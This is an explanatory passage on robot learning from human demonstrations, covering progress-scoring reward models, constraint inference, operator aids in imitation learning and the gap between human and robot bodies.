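People sometimes care about how an action is done. Someone who brushes a child's hair gently wants more than untangled hair, and there is no point in reaching the final position of a dance by a quicker route. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task with a clear end. In two of their simulated tasks, they also left speed out of the state because this improved performance. A robot trained that way can't use the score to learn that a person wanted a slow approach.

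Current systems show that a measure of progress can easily miss how the robot acts. Several companies and universities have trained large reward models, which take a video of a robot and score its progress on a written instruction. These models get the goal from the instruction, so they don't have to infer it from a demonstrator. But many learn to measure progress from the timing of successful demonstrations, so a frame halfway through the recording counts as half done.

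In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three such models. In one video, a robot was supposed to lift a lid off a bowl without hitting the bowl, but hit it. In another, it spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate. All three models gave high scores to the lid video, and two kept raising their scores while the nuts spilled. When asked which of two attempts was better, the models agreed with people 72 to 77 per cent of the time on picking and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent on using tools. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

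Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, compared 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. When a robot lost ground or didn't finish, the scores from nearly two thirds of the models usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. In one video, a robot knocked over a shelf while putting books back. Of nine models examined on this video, five lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before.

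*Yuheng* (2026) attributes this optimism to labels based on elapsed time. *Robometer* (2026) therefore also trains on comparisons between whole recordings, which can include failures. This should help a model detect spilled nuts, but only if the comparisons penalise spilling. A model also needs comparisons in which both attempts succeed but one is gentler, or it won't learn to favour gentleness.

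### Short cuts through places a person avoided

Suppose a joystick moves the cup along one axis at a time. The person moves the cup right and then forward, in an L-shaped path. If the controls forced this path, a robot that can move diagonally should cut the corner. But the recording would be the same if the person had deliberately gone around a laptop on the diagonal.

Li and colleagues' method fills in good scores all along the diagonal because it trusts both ends. Even a low score over the laptop would do little to stop the robot, because its rewards are the changes in score. Ignoring discounting, these add up to the final score minus the initial one, whatever happens in between. A path that drops from 0.3 to 0 over the laptop and then rises to 1 earns 0.7 points, the same as a path that rises steadily from 0.3 to 1. Since later rewards count for slightly less, the robot also has an incentive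 to arrive sooner.

Other researchers infer the opposite, that a good route the person didn't take must be forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes that the learner already knows the reward. The learner looks for the restriction that makes the demonstrations most probable by ruling out as many routes as possible that it expected but didn't see.

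For example, a learner might expect a hurried person to take the diagonal 73 per cent of the time and the L-shaped path 27 per cent. Three L-shaped paths in a row are about 51 times as probable when the diagonal is forbidden as when the person is free to take it. They are also about 51 times as probable when the joystick can't move diagonally.

Scobee and Sastry don't distinguish what a demonstrator is prohibited from doing from what it is unable to do, because their definition of a constraint covers both. One of their examples is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 metres per second squared because of its engine. A more powerful car should still obey the speed limit, but it can accelerate faster.

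More recent work has the same difficulty. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) generate nearby paths that would have earned more reward and use them as evidence of what is forbidden. (Jonnavittula and Losey generate worse paths instead.) The learner can then find out about dangers without anyone demonstrating them. But if the demonstrator had slow controls, faster paths would also earn more reward, and the learner could conclude that moving fast is forbidden.

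Recordings from before and after a change can again help tell the two apart. Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used later recordings to detect a new obstacle. In the cup example, a designer could move the laptop onto the L-shaped path. If the person now goes forward first, then to the right, they are avoiding the laptop, and the robot should avoid it too.

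### Giving the operator better tools

Designers can remove some of a demonstrator's physical restrictions during the demonstration instead of accounting for them afterward. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues, 2025) lets an operator hand over parts of a movement to the robot by pressing a button, speaking or using a menu. One aid locks the gripper's angle so a trembling hand can't tilt it. Others move the gripper to a preset viewpoint, save a position for later, or run a fixed routine such as unscrewing a cap, which would take a person several turns of the wrist. The recording includes each command, and the robot learns when to trigger the aids itself.

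In simulation, the researchers added aids to existing recordings at points where an operator might have used them, and kept only the recordings in which the task still succeeded. The success rate rose from 0.372 to 0.531 for fitting a square nut over a peg, and from 0.203 to 0.323 for putting a mug away in a drawer. Each figure comes from 1,500 attempts.

Better recordings explain little of this improvement. When the robot learned from the assisted recordings but couldn't trigger the aids, success was 0.243 for the mug and only 0.297 for the nut, lower than with the original recordings. The aid in the peg task also compensated more for the robot's limited view than for the operator's limited control. The robot's only camera was on its wrist and couldn't see the peg while the robot picked up the nut, so the aid moved the camera to a better position.

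On a real robot, the clearest benefit came from the unscrewing routine. The robot removed the cap in 14 of 21 attempts when it could trigger the routine, and in 8 of 21 when it had to copy the turning from the recordings. When copying, it tended to lift the cap too soon, because a closed cap looks much like one that has been turned once. In the other two tasks, which involved drawing up and transferring liquid, the results differed by only one or two attempts. Both versions learned from assisted recordings, so these tests don't show how much the aids helped the operators.

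The method copies behaviour without inferring a goal, but its recordings could help a learner that does infer goals. An operator who locks the gripper's angle shows that they want it to stay the same, whereas an ordinary recording shows only how well they held it. However, designers have to build each aid, such as the angle lock, by hand, so they need to know beforehand which movements people will find difficult.

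### From human bodies to robot bodies

Engineers increasingly train robots on recordings of people using their own hands, which are much faster and easier to collect than teleoperated demonstrations. The demonstrations are then limited by the human body instead of a joystick. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes the resulting "embodiment gap": hands and grippers differ in shape, in how they can move and in how they touch things, so even a perfectly understood demonstration doesn't translate directly into robot actions.

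*HoMMI* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) converts human movements into ones a robot can make. People carry two hand-held grippers with phones attached and wear a third phone on a cap. A program learns from these recordings where the grippers should go next and which point to look at. A separate controller then finds movements of the robot's arms, torso and wheeled base that take the grippers there without the robot exceeding its joint limits, colliding with itself or tipping over.

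The robot's neck can turn in only two ways, so it often can't copy a person's head movements. Using the point a person looked at, rather than the position of their head, separates what they were doing from how their body did it. But the designers built in this separation in advance and only for the head, so the robot still learns to follow the paths of people's hands, including any detour caused by a stiff shoulder.

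Larger systems differ mainly in how they convert human motion into robot actions, according to *EXE* (2026). Some estimate the hand's position and apply rules engineers wrote for each robot. Others learn a common code for human and robot movements. *EXE* divides this code into a position part shared by all bodies and a part specific to each body, and links only the shared part to language.

Other systems use robot data to handle the difference between human and robot bodies. *Ego-CEVR* (2026) learns the context of a task by predicting what will happen next in videos, then learns the actions from robot demonstrations. *HumanScale* (2026) also trains on human video first, then uses a smaller amount of robot data to adapt to the robot's body. Results on unfamiliar tasks kept improving with more hours of initial training on human video, but stopped improving with more hours of initial training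 on robot data. *AtomEgo* (2026) includes recordings of people and robots doing matching tasks, and warns that carelessly mixing data from different bodies can make a robot perform worse.

These systems convert movements without inferring what the person wanted. They can learn from their robot data that a gripper has to approach a cup differently from a hand, but not whether the person wanted the cup 8 mm left of centre. If people in the videos pause to change their grip because their wrists can't turn any further, a robot whose wrist turns freely may learn to pause too.

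Two systems come closer to inferring a goal, because they reward a robot for moving an object as the person did and let it find its own movements in simulation. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) rewards the robot for matching the object's position at each moment. This worked better than following a simplified path from start to finish, but it also makes the person's pace part of the goal. *X-Sim* (2025) moves on to the next target position as soon as the robot reaches the current one, so a fast arm doesn't have to wait. A robot trained with either system would aim for a spot 8 mm left of the tray's centre if the person's cup had landed there, because both treat the recorded position as the intended one.
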